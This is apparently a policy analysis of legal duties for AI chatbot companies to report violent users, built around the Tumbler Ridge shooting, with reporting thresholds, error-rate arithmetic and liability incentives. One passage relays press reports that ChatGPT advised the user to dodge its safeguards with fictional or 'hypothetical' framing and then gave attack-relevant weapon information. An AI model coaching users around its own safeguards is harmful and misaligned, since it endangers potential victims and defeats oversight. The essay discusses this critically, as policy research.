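A reporting law needs the most careful drafting where it covers apps built on another company's model. Suppose a tutoring company builds its app on a developer's model, and the developer's software flags a student's message about an attack. The developer may see only the tutoring company's account, while the tutoring company has the student's name but doesn't know the message was flagged. If the law covered only the developer, the police might get a report that doesn't identify the student, and if it covered only the tutoring company, they might get no report at all. A better rule would make each company responsible for what it knows and require the developer to alert the tutoring company promptly, so that one of them can send a complete report.

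Services that keep no data or encrypt it are harder to regulate. Exempting them would give other companies a reason to adopt the same design, but banning them would take away a privacy protection that hospitals, law firms and many ordinary users have good reasons to want. NCMEC warned before 2024 that encryption could reduce reports to the CyberTipline by up to 80%, according to Park. Reports did fall sharply in 2024, but this was probably due in part to the bundling of duplicate reports, so we can't tell from the fall how much encryption contributed.

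A reporting duty cannot work for a model that runs on a user's own computer. Some developers publish their models as files that anyone can download, and do not see what people do with them. Requiring these developers to monitor users would mean banning this kind of release or putting surveillance software on private computers.

### What if dangerous users go elsewhere?

A duty to report could even reduce the number of dangerous users the police hear about. Suppose a company's reviewers would spot 30 dangerous users a year, and the company now chooses to report 15 of them. A duty to report all 30 would double that number if they all kept using the service. But if more than half of them heard about the law and moved to an unmonitored system, the police would hear about fewer than 15. Those who left would also lose any crisis messages or other help the monitored service offered.

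Nobody knows how many users would leave. Van Rootselaar, the future attacker, opened a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI's ban, although other chatbots were available. People also keep uploading known abuse images to large online services, years after those services began scanning for them. Convenience and habit seem to keep many people on services where companies can detect what they do.

Someone who confides in a chatbot during a crisis, as Zhou did after a break-up, may not think about reporting laws. A person who spends months seeking help with a weapon has more time to find a private system and a stronger reason to use one. The duty would therefore probably lose more of its value against carefully planned attacks, which may be deadlier, than against impulsive threats.

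## How serious, likely and near must the danger be?

In June 2025, OpenAI's staff disagreed about whether to call the police about an account, even though they were applying the same company rule. Such disagreements arise easily because a reporting threshold usually combines several tests. Two reviewers can agree that a user might kill someone but disagree about whether it will happen soon.

### The parts of a threshold

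Most thresholds combine some of five factors: the type of harm, how strongly the company must believe the danger is real, how soon the harm might happen, whether the target is identifiable, and whether the user has the means or has begun to prepare.

The type of harm is the easiest question to settle. Cheon and colleagues found that HIPAA, the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act and California's rules for therapists all reserve disclosure for serious harm. A risk to property alone would not be enough. Whether to report a risk of suicide is a harder question. HIPAA lets clinicians tell the police that a patient may harm themselves, but Cheon and colleagues would send these cases to crisis services, partly because people who fear a coercive response may hide suicidal thoughts. Some users threaten both themselves and someone else, as Darren Zhou did when he wrote about shooting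 his former girlfriend and then himself. A law should make clear that the threat to the other person takes priority in such cases.

Laws usually use words, not probabilities, to describe how sure a reporter must be. A bank must report if it has "reason to suspect" a crime, which is a low bar. OpenAI's word "credible" seems to set a higher one. The "good faith" standard in the Stored Communications Act requires only that the company honestly believes there is an emergency, and an honest reviewer can believe that on thin evidence.

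How much belief a law should require depends on what a report achieves. Let *p* be the chance that a user is dangerous, *B* the average good that comes from reporting a dangerous user, and *H* the average harm of reporting a harmless one. Reporting does more good than harm when

*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*).

If *B* is 99 times as large as *H*, companies should report anyone who is more than 1% likely to be dangerous. If the police can rarely do anything useful, so that *B* is only four times *H*, the threshold rises to 20%. Nobody seems to have measured *B* or *H* for chatbot reports, so any threshold is partly a guess about how well the police will respond.

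Cheon and colleagues argue that requiring a threat to be imminent and have an identifiable target makes a referral more likely to prevent the harm and less likely to rest on speculation. But someone buying weapons for an attack next spring may be more dangerous than someone who is furious tonight, and an early report gives the police more time.

California's rule for therapists requires an identifiable victim, whereas HIPAA and the Stored Communications Act do not. The requirement makes sense when a therapist is supposed to warn the victim, but less so when an AI provider calls the police, because officers mainly need the user's name and address to visit them.

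Finally, there is evidence of means or preparation. Diab notes that professionals who assess threats consider intent, capability and inclination. Having a gun is evidence of capability. Buying one is also evidence of intent, because it takes more commitment than writing about one.

A law can require that the danger be serious, likely and near, or it can let strong evidence on one of these make up for weak evidence on another. Requiring all three makes the rule predictable, but a company could then stay silent about a user who had collected weapons but not yet chosen a date. Letting reviewers weigh the three together avoids that gap, though two companies might treat the same conversation differently.

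### What the Tumbler Ridge messages reportedly contained

The public still knows about the conversations only second-hand. The most detailed account is a Mother Jones investigation from September 2026, which the Canadian site The Tyee ran in November as Follman's *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (2026). The magazine did not disclose its sources, and OpenAI had not responded to requests for comment two days later, according to The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026).

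According to this version of events, OpenAI closed Jesse Van Rootselaar's first account because she had asked ChatGPT for help with scenarios in which a killer attacked a real, well-known shopping mall. On her second account, ChatGPT reportedly told her how to get past its safeguards by presenting violent requests as fictional or hypothetical and leaving out real places. When she added "hypothetically" to a prompt, it described how effective a shotgun would be in a crowded classroom and estimated the number of victims.

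*Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes a further media report from November, which alleges that in the months before the attack ChatGPT also advised her on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories. If those exchanges took place on the later account, the reviewers who banned the original one could not have seen them.

Other evidence comes from people arguing for a particular outcome. Owen and Hayes' *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a policy brief in favour of regulating chatbots in Canada, says that OpenAI's software flagged the conversations several times in June 2025. Victims' lawyers allege that OpenAI's investigators found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people", OPB reported. In the denials OPB quotes, OpenAI disputes the lawyers' account of who made the decision and why,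 but does not address what the messages contained.

The RCMP said in September that every company it had asked for records had complied, so investigators have probably read much more than the public has. The court-ordered release will leave out the exchanges on weapons and explosives, which are the most likely to show whether Van Rootselaar had begun to prepare.

### Four tests on one set of facts

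The table shows how four existing tests would apply to the reported messages if each test covered chatbots and violence. It assumes that the press reports are accurate and that a reviewer had read the messages from both ChatGPT accounts, although OpenAI says it found the later account only after the attack.

| Test and where it comes from | Would it have required a report on the banned account? | And on the later account? | Unknown without the full logs |
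|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent violation (child abuse material) | Probably not | Unclear | Whether she had already committed a crime, such as making an illegal weapon part |
| Reason to suspect (banks) | Probably | Probably | Whether the messages offered an innocent explanation, such as a story or a game |
| Serious threat to an identifiable victim (Californian therapists) | Probably not | Unclear | Whether she said she would hurt anyone, and whether she named a person or a school |
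| Imminent and credible risk (OpenAI) | OpenAI decided not | Unclear | Whether she gave a date or had a weapon, and how close to the attack she wrote |

The apparent-violation test does poorly because it requires a crime that has already happened, and typing a threat to a chatbot may not be a crime. Cheon and colleagues point out that some laws against threats presuppose that the words reached another person, or could have.

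"Reason to suspect" is the only one of the four that would fairly clearly have required a report. Some OpenAI staff suspected real danger, and a real mall is harder to dismiss as fiction than an invented one. But it would also cover a great many other users.

The original account fails the identifiable-victim test because OpenAI could not have said which shoppers were in danger. A Canadian court might be more flexible, since the Supreme Court accepted sex workers in one part of Vancouver as a specific enough group. But Van Rootselaar attacked her home and a school, not the mall, so warning the mall would have protected nobody. Officers who went to see her would at least have been talking to the right person.

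The imminence test is the hardest one for OpenAI's critics to argue was met, because the attack came about eight months after the ban. If "imminent" means about to happen, management was arguably right that the June messages did not qualify. An outside regulator applying the same words might have agreed, so a law that simply made OpenAI's 2025 rule compulsory might have made no difference.

It also matters which version of that rule the reviewers used. O'Leary's letter describes a test of planning, while Geist and an earlier Mother Jones article (2026) describe a test of risk. A user can pose a risk without having written down a plan.

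This account alone is a poor basis for choosing a threshold, because the threshold would apply to everyone who writes similar things. Outsiders have not seen the other accounts that OpenAI banned for violence that summer, and most of their owners presumably hurt nobody.

### Proposals for a legal threshold

British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for national rules on when AI companies should contact the police, Geist notes. His call is more about who should set the threshold than where it should be, since national rules could be strict or lax. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, has since asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to hold companies responsible for what their AI systems do, but that request does not concern reporting users.

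In a Minnesota law journal, Van Dort proposes a tipline staffed by experts but uses two different thresholds for reports. The tipline is meant for "credible threats of serious imminent harm", but companies would send in whatever their algorithms flagged as a serious threat. The second, broader threshold would have covered the Tumbler Ridge account, which OpenAI's software flagged. Van Dort concedes that the law might not entirely resolve a case like that, where it was not clear that a threat was imminent. The proposal is attractive because it would move the hardest judgments from companies to the tipline's experts. But the experts would have no more information about the user than the companies did, unless they could consult police or health records.

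Cheon and colleagues set a higher threshold, with an exception for concrete preparations. The exception would allow a referral, without requiring one, only if the conversation plainly showed means and preparations and a person had confirmed both an intent to attack and a realistic possibility of carrying it out. On the reported facts, it might not have covered Van Rootselaar's original account, because nothing published shows that she described preparations there. It might well have covered her later account if she was actually making the weapon accessories she asked about.

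This proposal seems the most useful because it replaces a guess about timing with something a reviewer can look for in the text. Its weak point is confirming intent, since a reviewer who reads that a user has bought a gun can only infer what it is for.

Diab opposes any compulsory threshold because no wording would give AI providers the facts they lack, and thinks a central body that sorted the reports would have the same problem. Diab would rather have governments negotiate voluntary standards with each large provider, with help from the police and mental health professionals. Diab reports that in March Canada's AI minister obtained Sam Altman's assurance that OpenAI would re-examine past cases under its new rules to see whether it should report any. That review would show how many banned users fall between the old threshold and the new one, but OpenAI has not promised to publish the number.

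Geist also opposes compulsory police reports, but says that if the thresholds companies disclose look too strict, government should help develop uniform requirements that better balance safety and privacy. Geist and Eby could therefore both accept a national standard, and they differ mainly on whether Canada needs more reports to the police.

Diab's objection is fairly strong for ambiguous messages but much weaker for explicit ones such as Zhou's. OpenAI did not need Zhou's medical history to see that somebody should check on his former girlfriend.

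### Can reviewers tell fiction from intent?

People ask chatbots for help with crime novels and violent games, and they vent about people they would never hurt. Any reporting threshold that depends on belief that a user is dangerous requires a reviewer to distinguish these users from the few who intend violence.

The reported Tumbler Ridge messages make it harder to decide how a law should treat fiction. If ChatGPT did suggest the fictional framing, then "hypothetically" was a way to get an answer, and it can't help anyone judge whether the user was harmless. Exempting fiction would let any dangerous user avoid a report by using the same framing, but treating fiction like a real plan would expose thriller writers to police visits.

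Reviewers can treat the fiction label as weak evidence and look for facts that a story does not need, such as the writer's own access to a gun or the layout of the writer's own school. They can also read the account's other conversations. A novelist's requests will often include characters, drafts and plot problems, while someone fixated on an attack may keep returning to the same scene after abandoning the supposed story. These signs are not decisive, because careful novelists also want realistic details, and ChatGPT reportedly advised Van Rootselaar to leave out real locations, which are among the details most likely to alarm a reviewer.

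AI companies have not published figures on how often their reviewers correctly distinguish fiction from real threats. An outside body could test this by giving reviewers a mix of fiction and anonymized messages from closed criminal cases, then counting both kinds of mistake. Until someone does, there isn't enough evidence to say confidently whether reviewers can tell the difference.

Unlike a therapist, who can ask what a patient means, OpenAI's reviewers only read what users write, as far as its published process shows. Two bills would have the company respond to the user directly, which might help the user and clear up some of the ambiguity.

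### Interrupting the conversation instead

Canada's Bill C-34 would require a chatbot service to act when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, an intention to self-harm, or an intention to kill or seriously injure someone else. According to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), the service would have to immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service that can connect them to a human being who is available at that moment. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* calls these "emergency measures in crisis situations". A company that broke the law could face a penalty of up to $10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever is greater.

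The version of AB 1988 that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered in April (*AB 1988*, 2026) sets out two steps for responding to a "credible crisis expression", meaning a statement that reasonably indicates an intent or desire to harm oneself or others. The operator must judge this from context, not from keywords alone. The chatbot first warns the user and gives the details of the 988 crisis line. If the user makes another such statement within 72 hours, the chatbot must stop responding until a human moderator has reviewed the conversation, chosen a course of action and documented the reasons.

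| | Bill C-34 | AB 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Regulated chatbot services | Companion chatbots, which can include general ones such as ChatGPT |
| Response to a first statement | Interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a human crisis service | Warn the user and offer a crisis line |
| When the company's staff must review the chat | Not part of the crisis rule | After a second statement within 72 hours |
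| Telling the police | Not part of the crisis rule | Allowed under the operator's own published policy, but not required |

Neither bill appears to be law. The Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026) listed C-34 at second reading in late July, with no activity since its introduction on 10 June. Later regulations would set out much of the detail, and DLA Piper expects the changes to be several years away even if Parliament moves quickly. The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reports that Sharma welcomed the bill but saw shortfalls in it. AB 1988 was before the Assembly's privacy committee on 16 April 2026, and the Health Committee was to consider it next.

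The Canadian approach has an advantage over a police report because mistakes do little harm. A novelist who gets an unwanted offer of counselling can just close it. Companies could therefore act on much weaker evidence than they would need to justify sending officers to someone's home. A crisis worker could also ask whether the user has a gun or a particular target, and might then be able to alert someone.

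However, C-34 would only require the service to direct users to help, which they could decline. The duty would also apply only if the user had expressed an intention. Someone who asks about a shooting "hypothetically" has not clearly expressed one, so the duty, read literally, might not cover the later Tumbler Ridge account.

AB 1988 deals better with indirect language because it covers statements that, read in context, indicate a desire to harm others. Van Rootselaar described violent scenarios over several days in June 2025, which could have triggered a pause and a human review under the bill. OpenAI's staff did review the account, but the bill would have added a written reason for the decision, which a court or regulator might later have been able to examine.

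The two-step design works better for a user whose distress is building than for one with a plan. A user who announced an attack for that evening would get a warning, but the bill would not require anyone to read the message unless the user made a second such statement. A determined user would also learn from the warning that a second statement would bring in a human reviewer, and would know not to make one. An operator could choose to review the first message, and a law should probably require this for explicit threats to other people.

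### What a three-tier rule would gain

A company that can only report a user or do nothing will make many bad choices in the middle. A law could instead set three levels:

- The company must report if a trained reviewer finds, from facts in the conversation, a real prospect of serious violence to others, together with a near date or concrete preparations.
- It may report if the reviewer has serious concerns about violence but sees neither.
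- It must offer support if the user seems distressed or fixated on violence but the reviewer has no good reason to think they will act.

American law already has part of this structure. Online services must report apparent child abuse offences and may report ones that a user seems to be planning. The support tier would be new, and C-34 offers a reasonable model for it.

The main benefit is that each response could have its own standard of evidence. Legislators could keep the compulsory tier narrow and still provide a response to cases that fall below it, and reviewers would have an alternative to calling the police in doubtful cases. Zhou's messages would fall into the compulsory tier before his deadline passed. A user who wrote angrily about a colleague and then calmed down would be offered help without getting a police record.

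Based on public information, the original Tumbler Ridge account would probably fall into the middle tier. OpenAI would then have had the same choice as in June 2025, and management could have made the same decision. Lowering the threshold for compulsory reporting enough to cover that account would also cover many users who had named a real place but meant no harm.

A better remedy would be to make the middle tier more demanding. When a company bans someone over violent messages but decides not to report them, the law could require it to give a written reason and get a second opinion from a threat-assessment specialist outside its management, who could overrule the decision. In June 2025, that would have put the disagreement among OpenAI's staff before someone with no stake in the company's reputation, though it would not have guaranteed a call to the police.

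## How many reports would there be, and who should read them?

OpenAI's roughly 200 referrals in three months reflect its own choices about whom to report. A legal duty might produce about as many reports or many times more, depending largely on how often software and reviewers mistake harmless people for dangerous ones. The example below uses assumed figures and does not describe a real company.

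### A worked example

Suppose an AI provider has a billion users, and 100 of them are planning an attack. A billion users is realistic, since more than 900 million people were using ChatGPT each week by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The figure of 100 is a guess, because nobody knows how many attackers confide in a chatbot.

The company's software flags 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags one in 10,000 other users. That gives 90 true flags and about 100,000 false ones, so about one flag in 1,100 concerns an attacker.

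Reviewers then read every flagged conversation. They keep 90% of the true flags and dismiss 99% of the false ones. The company reports 81 attackers and misses the other 19. It also reports about 1,000 harmless people, so about 7.5% of its reports are right.

Most of the reports in this example are wrong, even though the software and the reviewers are both very good. There are about ten million harmless users for every attacker, so even a tiny error rate produces many wrong reports.

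The next table changes one assumption at a time. The last row assumes that reviewers are as accurate as the English clinicians Whiting and colleagues studied. Those clinicians identified 40% of the patients who became violent and cleared 89% of the others.

| Assumption changed | Attackers reported | Harmless people reported | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% |
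| 1,000 attackers instead of 100 | 810 | 1,000 | 45% |
| Software catches 50% of attackers | 45 | 1,000 | 4.3% |
| One false flag per 1,000 users | 81 | 10,000 | 0.8% |
| One false flag per 100,000 users | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Reviewers dismiss only 90% of false flags | 81 | 10,000 | 0.8% |
| Reviewers do as well as the clinicians | 36 | 11,300 | 0.3% |

Reducing false flags improves the reports far more than catching extra attackers. Software that caught all 100 attackers would add only nine correct reports, while software that raised a tenth as many false flags would prevent 900 mistaken reports. However, a company can usually reduce false flags only by making its software less sensitive, so it misses more attackers.

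The workload also depends on how often the software makes these mistakes. If it produces 100,000 false flags a year and each takes ten minutes to read, about ten full-time reviewers could handle them. If it produces that many every week, the company needs about 500 reviewers and will report about 52,000 harmless people a year, some of them more than once. OpenAI's reported backlog could mean that it gets a lot of flags or that its review team is too small.

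### What the published figures suggest

OpenAI has published estimates of how many users show signs of a mental health emergency, but not of how many threaten other people. In a given week, 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% express suicidal intent, according to Platformer. With 800 million weekly users, that was 560,000 and 1.2 million people, respectively.

Very few of these people are a danger to anyone else, but some of what they write may look alarming. The share showing signs of psychosis or mania is seven times the false-flag rate in the worked example. If the software wrongly flagged one in seven of them as a violent threat, they would produce as many false flags in one week as there are in the whole example.

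AI providers don't appear to have published error rates for software that looks for threats against other people. The nearest evidence concerns suicide. In *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, Brinsa reports that two of four linked parent accounts received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations. This may be the same test as in the report on ChatGPT's warnings to families that Chakarian (2026) covered in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*. Four accounts are too few to estimate a miss rate, and the software may have detected the danger but failed to send an alert. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that detection works 90% of the time.

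The clinicians' results are better evidence of how well human reviewers would do, although predicting violence over a year is a different task from sorting flagged chats. People reading transcripts probably wouldn't do much better than clinicians who had met their patients, except with explicit threats such as Darren Zhou's.

Whether 7.5% is good enough depends on who receives the reports and what they do with them. At that rate, about 12 harmless people are reported for every attacker, so reporting does more good than harm only if the benefit of reporting an attacker is more than about 12 times the harm of reporting someone harmless. That seems plausible if a mistaken report leads to a discreet check of police records, but less so if it leads to armed officers at the door.

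### What each recipient could add

Whoever receives a report should know or be able to do something that the company cannot. In the post that Rijo describes, OpenAI acknowledged that police, families and mental health professionals bring "critical authority, context and real-world reach". Different recipients would bring different strengths.

| Recipient | What it could add to a transcript | Main weakness |
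|---|---|---|
| Local police | Earlier visits to the address, knowledge of local people, officers who can go there | Little experience of reading chatbot conversations |
| National police unit | Specialist analysts, national records, contacts abroad | Must still find the right local force |
| Clearinghouse | Consistent sorting, reports from several AI companies | May have no access to police or health records |
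| Agency like FINTRAC | Legal power to hold reports back from the police, analysis of links between them | Built for patterns that develop over months |
| Clinical crisis team | A conversation with the user, and perhaps a treatment history | Cannot stop someone who is armed |

Local police could have added context in the Tumbler Ridge case, and their records could also help sort through many reports. Suppose police find a relevant record, such as a seized gun or an earlier violent incident, for 60% of the attackers in the worked example and 5% of the harmless people. The people with records would then be about 49 attackers and 50 harmless people, so roughly half would be dangerous, up from 7.5% before the check.

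The percentages are invented, but the method is sound as long as police records are much more common among attackers than among other people. It would still leave 32 attackers among the people with no record, so the lack of a record is not a good reason to close a case. A record may also depend more on how heavily police patrol a person's neighbourhood than on how dangerous that person is.

A small local force may rarely see a chatbot transcript, and its officers may not know how to interpret one. A national unit could gain experience and keep specialists on duty for bombs, biological weapons and cyberattacks. But it would add a step, and the unit might struggle to find the right local force, as German federal police often did with Article 18 notices.

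A clinical team may be the best recipient when a user is angry or unwell but has no apparent plan. The team can ask the user what they meant, which reviewers and clearinghouses don't normally do. U.S. privacy law may limit this option. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, its emergency exception lets a company disclose messages only to a governmental entity, so the company might need the user's consent or a new exception to share them with a private crisis service.

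Canadian law lets a wider range of people receive the information. Its private-sector privacy act allows disclosure without consent "to a person who needs the information" because of an emergency threatening someone's life, health or security. *The Tumbler Ridge Tragedy Reveals Canada’s AI Regulation Failure* (Bélisle-Pipon, 2026) says this exception was meant for clear-cut crises and suits ambiguous warning signs poorly. A foreign company that is unsure whether the exception applies has a reason not to disclose.

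### Should an independent body screen reports first?

Bélisle-Pipon, a health ethicist at Simon Fraser University, wants Canada to create an independent digital safety commission. AI companies would send it their most worrying cases, and trained threat-assessment professionals would make the final decision instead of the companies. A report would not automatically bring armed police to someone's home.

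The argument is based on a comparison with therapy. Therapists' duty to warn relies on their training to distinguish violent thoughts from an intention to act on them. Bélisle-Pipon objects that the people judging chatbot conversations are software engineers and content moderators, not forensic psychologists. This is slightly unfair to OpenAI, which says that mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. But those experts work within OpenAI's process, and OpenAI decides when to consult them.

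An article in The Tyee (2026) also calls for an independent body. It stresses that this body should be accountable under public law and that Parliament should set the threshold for reporting.

Diab takes the idea of a screening body seriously but doubts it would work. Such a body could reduce over-reporting and clarify who is accountable. Canada's financial intelligence unit, FINTRAC, is a precedent. Diab also mentions the EU's digital services coordinators, but they are a weaker precedent because they oversee companies' compliance with the rules.

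Diab's main objection is that the body would receive the same fragments of conversation that the company already had. Better-trained readers still would not know whether the user owned a gun. AI companies would also still have to scan millions of private conversations, so moving the final decision to the body would not reduce the monitoring.

The objection about missing context is convincing if the body reviewing reports can read only what companies send, but much weaker if it can also check police records or ask a local clinician to make contact. Bélisle-Pipon's essay does not specify what records the commission could see, which matters more than whether it is independent. Wide access would put privacy at risk, because a mistaken report could lead officials to open a harmless person's medical file. A reasonable compromise would let the commission check police and firearms records first,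 and seek health information only if those records and the conversation together suggested a serious danger.

Diab's second objection stands. No choice of recipient changes how much an AI company has to scan to produce the reports.

### What can a threat assessment team do?

A threat assessment team usually includes police officers, mental health professionals and others who know the setting, such as school staff. It gathers information about a worrying person, decides what kind of help or restriction might reduce the danger, and checks again later. Unlike a reviewer who has to decide from a transcript, the team can find out more before acting. It can also try something mild first, then try something else if that fails.

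No study appears to have tested such a team on reports from AI companies, and evidence from other settings might not carry over. A school team can talk to a student's teachers and friends, but a team that receives an account name and an email address first has to work out who the person is.

A single team would find it hard to prove that it prevents attacks. If 7.5% of the people reported were planning one, a team that handled 50 cases would expect to see about four people planning attacks. If none of the four attacked, the team might have stopped them, or they might have changed their minds on their own. If one did attack, that would be little evidence of how well the team had handled the other three.

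Researchers could get an earlier answer by pooling many teams' cases and measuring more common outcomes, such as further threats, contact with a victim or whether the person accepted treatment. They could also compare responses to doubtful cases, for instance by randomly choosing whether a clinician or a police officer makes first contact. Such an experiment would be much harder to justify for explicit threats.

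### How fast must a report travel?

Unlike a bank's suspicious activity report, a warning about an attack tonight has to reach someone who can act within hours. Every extra recipient could delay the warning, and the first possible delay is the company's own backlog.

There should be two routes for reports. If a reviewer thinks someone could be hurt within a day or so, the company should contact the police where the user or the target is, and copy the report to the national body. Less urgent reports could go to the national body for screening. A company that cannot find the right police force would need to be able to call the national body at any hour.

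Such a desk needs more staff than the reports alone would require. The 1,081 reports a year in the worked example amount to about three a day. If each took a specialist four hours, fewer than three full-time staff could handle them all. But keeping one desk open around the clock takes just over five people, before allowing for sickness or two emergencies at once. For a small country, it may be cheaper to add trained staff to an existing police emergency centre than to build a separate body.

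### Reports that cross borders

The large AI providers are mostly American but have customers all over the world, so most reports about violent chatbot users could concern people outside the United States, as most CyberTipline reports do.

The Tumbler Ridge case suggests that OpenAI did not have a suitable contact in the Canadian police. The day after the shooting, its officials had a meeting, scheduled weeks earlier, with a representative of the British Columbia government about opening an office in Canada. The province says OpenAI did not mention that it might have evidence about the attack. On 12 February, two days after the shooting, OpenAI asked the province for contact information for the RCMP, according to Global News' *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*. OpenAI might have had the same trouble finding a contact before the attack.

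According to Rijo, the Brazilian farmer had allegedly discussed his plans with ChatGPT over two months, and OpenAI's report on him reached Brazil through the FBI. The advantage of this route is that OpenAI needs only one contact, and the FBI already knows whom to call abroad. But the report has to pass through a foreign police force before it reaches officers who can visit the user, and that force receives information about someone who may have no connection with its country.

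Reporting directly to a foreign government can be worse, because some governments treat criticism of their leaders as a threat to public safety. An AI provider that had to obey every country's reporting law could become an informant on dissidents. An international system would therefore need a narrow definition of danger that all its members accepted, such as a threat to kill or seriously injure someone. It should also let a clearinghouse refuse to forward a report that would likely lead to torture or political persecution.

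Countries that trust one another could copy the 24-hour contact points in the EU's rules on explosives ingredients. Even without a new law, AI companies could keep a shared list of these contacts and test it regularly.

### Keeping the volume manageable

The most effective way to limit the number of reports is to limit the harms a company must report. Lior (2026), in *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings*, suggests that a duty could begin with the most serious and credible threats. A duty to tell the police about suicidal users would produce far more reports, because OpenAI estimated that 1.2 million people a week were expressing suicidal intent. Even if only one in 1,000 of those cases led to a report, the police would get 1,200 a week, more than the worked example produces in total.

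Good reports also take less time to handle. The CyberTipline leaves most details to the company, with predictable results. A report about a violent user should have to include:

- the threatening messages, the chatbot's replies and enough of the surrounding conversation to show the context;
- when the user wrote the messages and where the company thinks the user is;
- what the company knows about the user's identity and how it knows;
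- whether a person read the conversation, and what made that person think the danger was real;
- anything that points the other way, such as signs that the user was writing a novel.

The chatbot's replies matter because both the Florida deputy and the Brazilian farmer's lawyer noted that they were missing. The last item would make a reviewer look for innocent explanations before sending the report, and would help an officer who had only a few minutes to read it.

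Collecting all this could delay an emergency call. A law could require only the threat, the location and any identifying details at first, and the rest within a day. OpenAI already sends some child-safety reports in stages. Its figures for the first half of 2025 include supplemental reports, which it files when it has more information about especially serious cases such as ongoing abuse.

Urgency labels work only if they have fixed meanings. "Urgent" could mean that the reviewer expects harm within 24 hours, and another label could cover concrete preparations with no date. The recipient should record whether it agreed with each label and tell the company how often it did. Otherwise, companies may mark everything urgent to protect themselves, as police suspected some platforms of doing with sextortion reports.

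Bundling could be even more useful for threats than for abuse images. In the United States, the family of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who killed himself in October 2025, is suing Google over his conversations with its Gemini chatbot. According to Lior, the lawsuit claims that Google flagged his account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content without restricting it. If a company sent a separate report for every flag, the recipient would have 38 files to open and might miss that they concerned the same person. A single file with a dated list of flags would save work and show whether the danger was growing. A company should still send a new alert when something changes, such as a user mentioning a gun for the first time.

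Bundling also changes what the totals mean, as the CyberTipline figures show, so companies should publish the number of people they report as well as the number of reports.

Feedback from the police is the only practical way for a company to learn how many of its reports were mistaken. The company could use that feedback to adjust its software and train its reviewers. If officers visit a user and no attack follows, the report may have been mistaken or the visit may have prevented an attack. Police should therefore record what they found, such as a weapon, a frightened victim or evidence that the user was writing a novel, as well as whether an attack took place. In the United States, police should comment on the quality of reports but not tell the company which users to look for, so that courts do not treat the company as a government agent.

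Somebody also has to pay for this work. A fee for each report, like the one Takáts proposes for banks, could help fund a screening body. But it would also give an AI company a small reason to withhold a real warning, and a doubtful report about violence may be worth far more than one about money. A yearly levy based on the number of users would raise money without making each report more expensive. Lawmakers should set it high enough to cover local police investigations as well as screening, because faster screening achieves little if police don't have time to visit the people ranked most urgent.

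## Should reporting companies be immune and silent ones liable?

The threat of a lawsuit could affect whether an AI company reports a particular user, because the victims of a single attack may claim hundreds of millions of dollars. A levy would barely affect that decision. Lawmakers can influence it by giving companies immunity for their reports, and by fining companies that stay silent or letting victims sue them.

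American law gives companies immunity for reporting and makes them liable for staying silent, both for banks and for online services that find child sexual abuse material. Each measure seems sensible by itself, since an honest report should not ruin a company and a company should not be free to ignore a murder plot. But together they can make reporting almost everyone the safest choice for a company.

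### The break-even rule

Suppose a reviewer thinks a user's threat has probability *p* of being real. Let *L* be the company's liability if it stays silent about a real threat, and *C* its cost if it reports a harmless person. *C* includes staff time, lost customers and any lawsuit by that person. For simplicity, assume that a correct decision costs nothing.

Silence then costs the company *p* × *L* on average, and reporting costs (1 − *p*) × *C*. A company that minimises its costs reports when

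(1 − *p*) × *C* < *p* × *L*,

which is the same as

*p* > *C* / (*L* + *C*).

This is close to the Takáts model of banks, except that a bank in that model pays for every report, not just for mistaken ones.

The table sets *L* at $100 million and uses the earlier worked example, in which reviewers pick out 1,081 of the roughly 100,000 people the software flags. About one in 11,000 of the people they dismiss is an attacker.

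| Cost of a wrongful report (*C*) | The company reports if the chance of a real threat is above | People it would report in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | About 1% | The 1,081 its reviewers picked out |
| $10,000 | About 1 in 10,000 | The same 1,081, by a narrow margin |
| $100 | About 1 in a million | All of the roughly 100,000 its software flagged |

In the last row, the reviewers' work is wasted because reporting a person costs the company less than dismissing the flag. Dismissing it costs about $9,000 on average, since the company has a 1-in-11,000 chance of losing $100 million. Reporting the person costs at most $100.

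Full immunity pushes a company towards that row. It removes lawsuits from *C* and leaves little except the time it takes to send a report and the risk of annoying customers. A wrongly reported person suffers as much as before, but the company doesn't have to compensate them.

Immunity alone doesn't give a company a reason to report. If *L* is zero, the formula gives a threshold of 100% however small *C* is, so the company would report only out of conscience or concern for its reputation.

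A company loses *C* when it reports a harmless person and *L* when it fails to report a dangerous one. Its interest matches the public's only if the ratio of *C* to *L* equals the ratio of the harm of a mistaken report to the good of a correct one. Suppose the public is best served when companies report anyone with at least a 1% chance of being dangerous. If *L* is $100 million, the company would have to lose about $1 million for every harmless person it reported, and no legislature is likely to impose a loss that large.

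Lawmakers could more easily reduce *L*. If a wrongful report cost $10,000, a penalty of just under $1 million for each missed case would also give a threshold of 1%. The maximum fines for failing to report child sexual abuse material are about that size.

In practice, *L* is the size of a claim multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A lawyer for the Tumbler Ridge victims expected to seek more than US$1 billion, according to CP24 (2026). If OpenAI thought it had a 10% chance of having to pay US$1 billion, *L* would be about US$100 million.

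The rule is better at predicting which way a law will push companies than how many reports they will make. OpenAI made about 200 referrals in three months, far fewer than a company in the bottom row would make. OpenAI may expect to win in court, worry about customers who dislike surveillance, or care about more than its costs.

### What conditional immunity could change

A law could grant immunity only to companies that acted in good faith, had a person read the conversation, and sent only the data the police needed.

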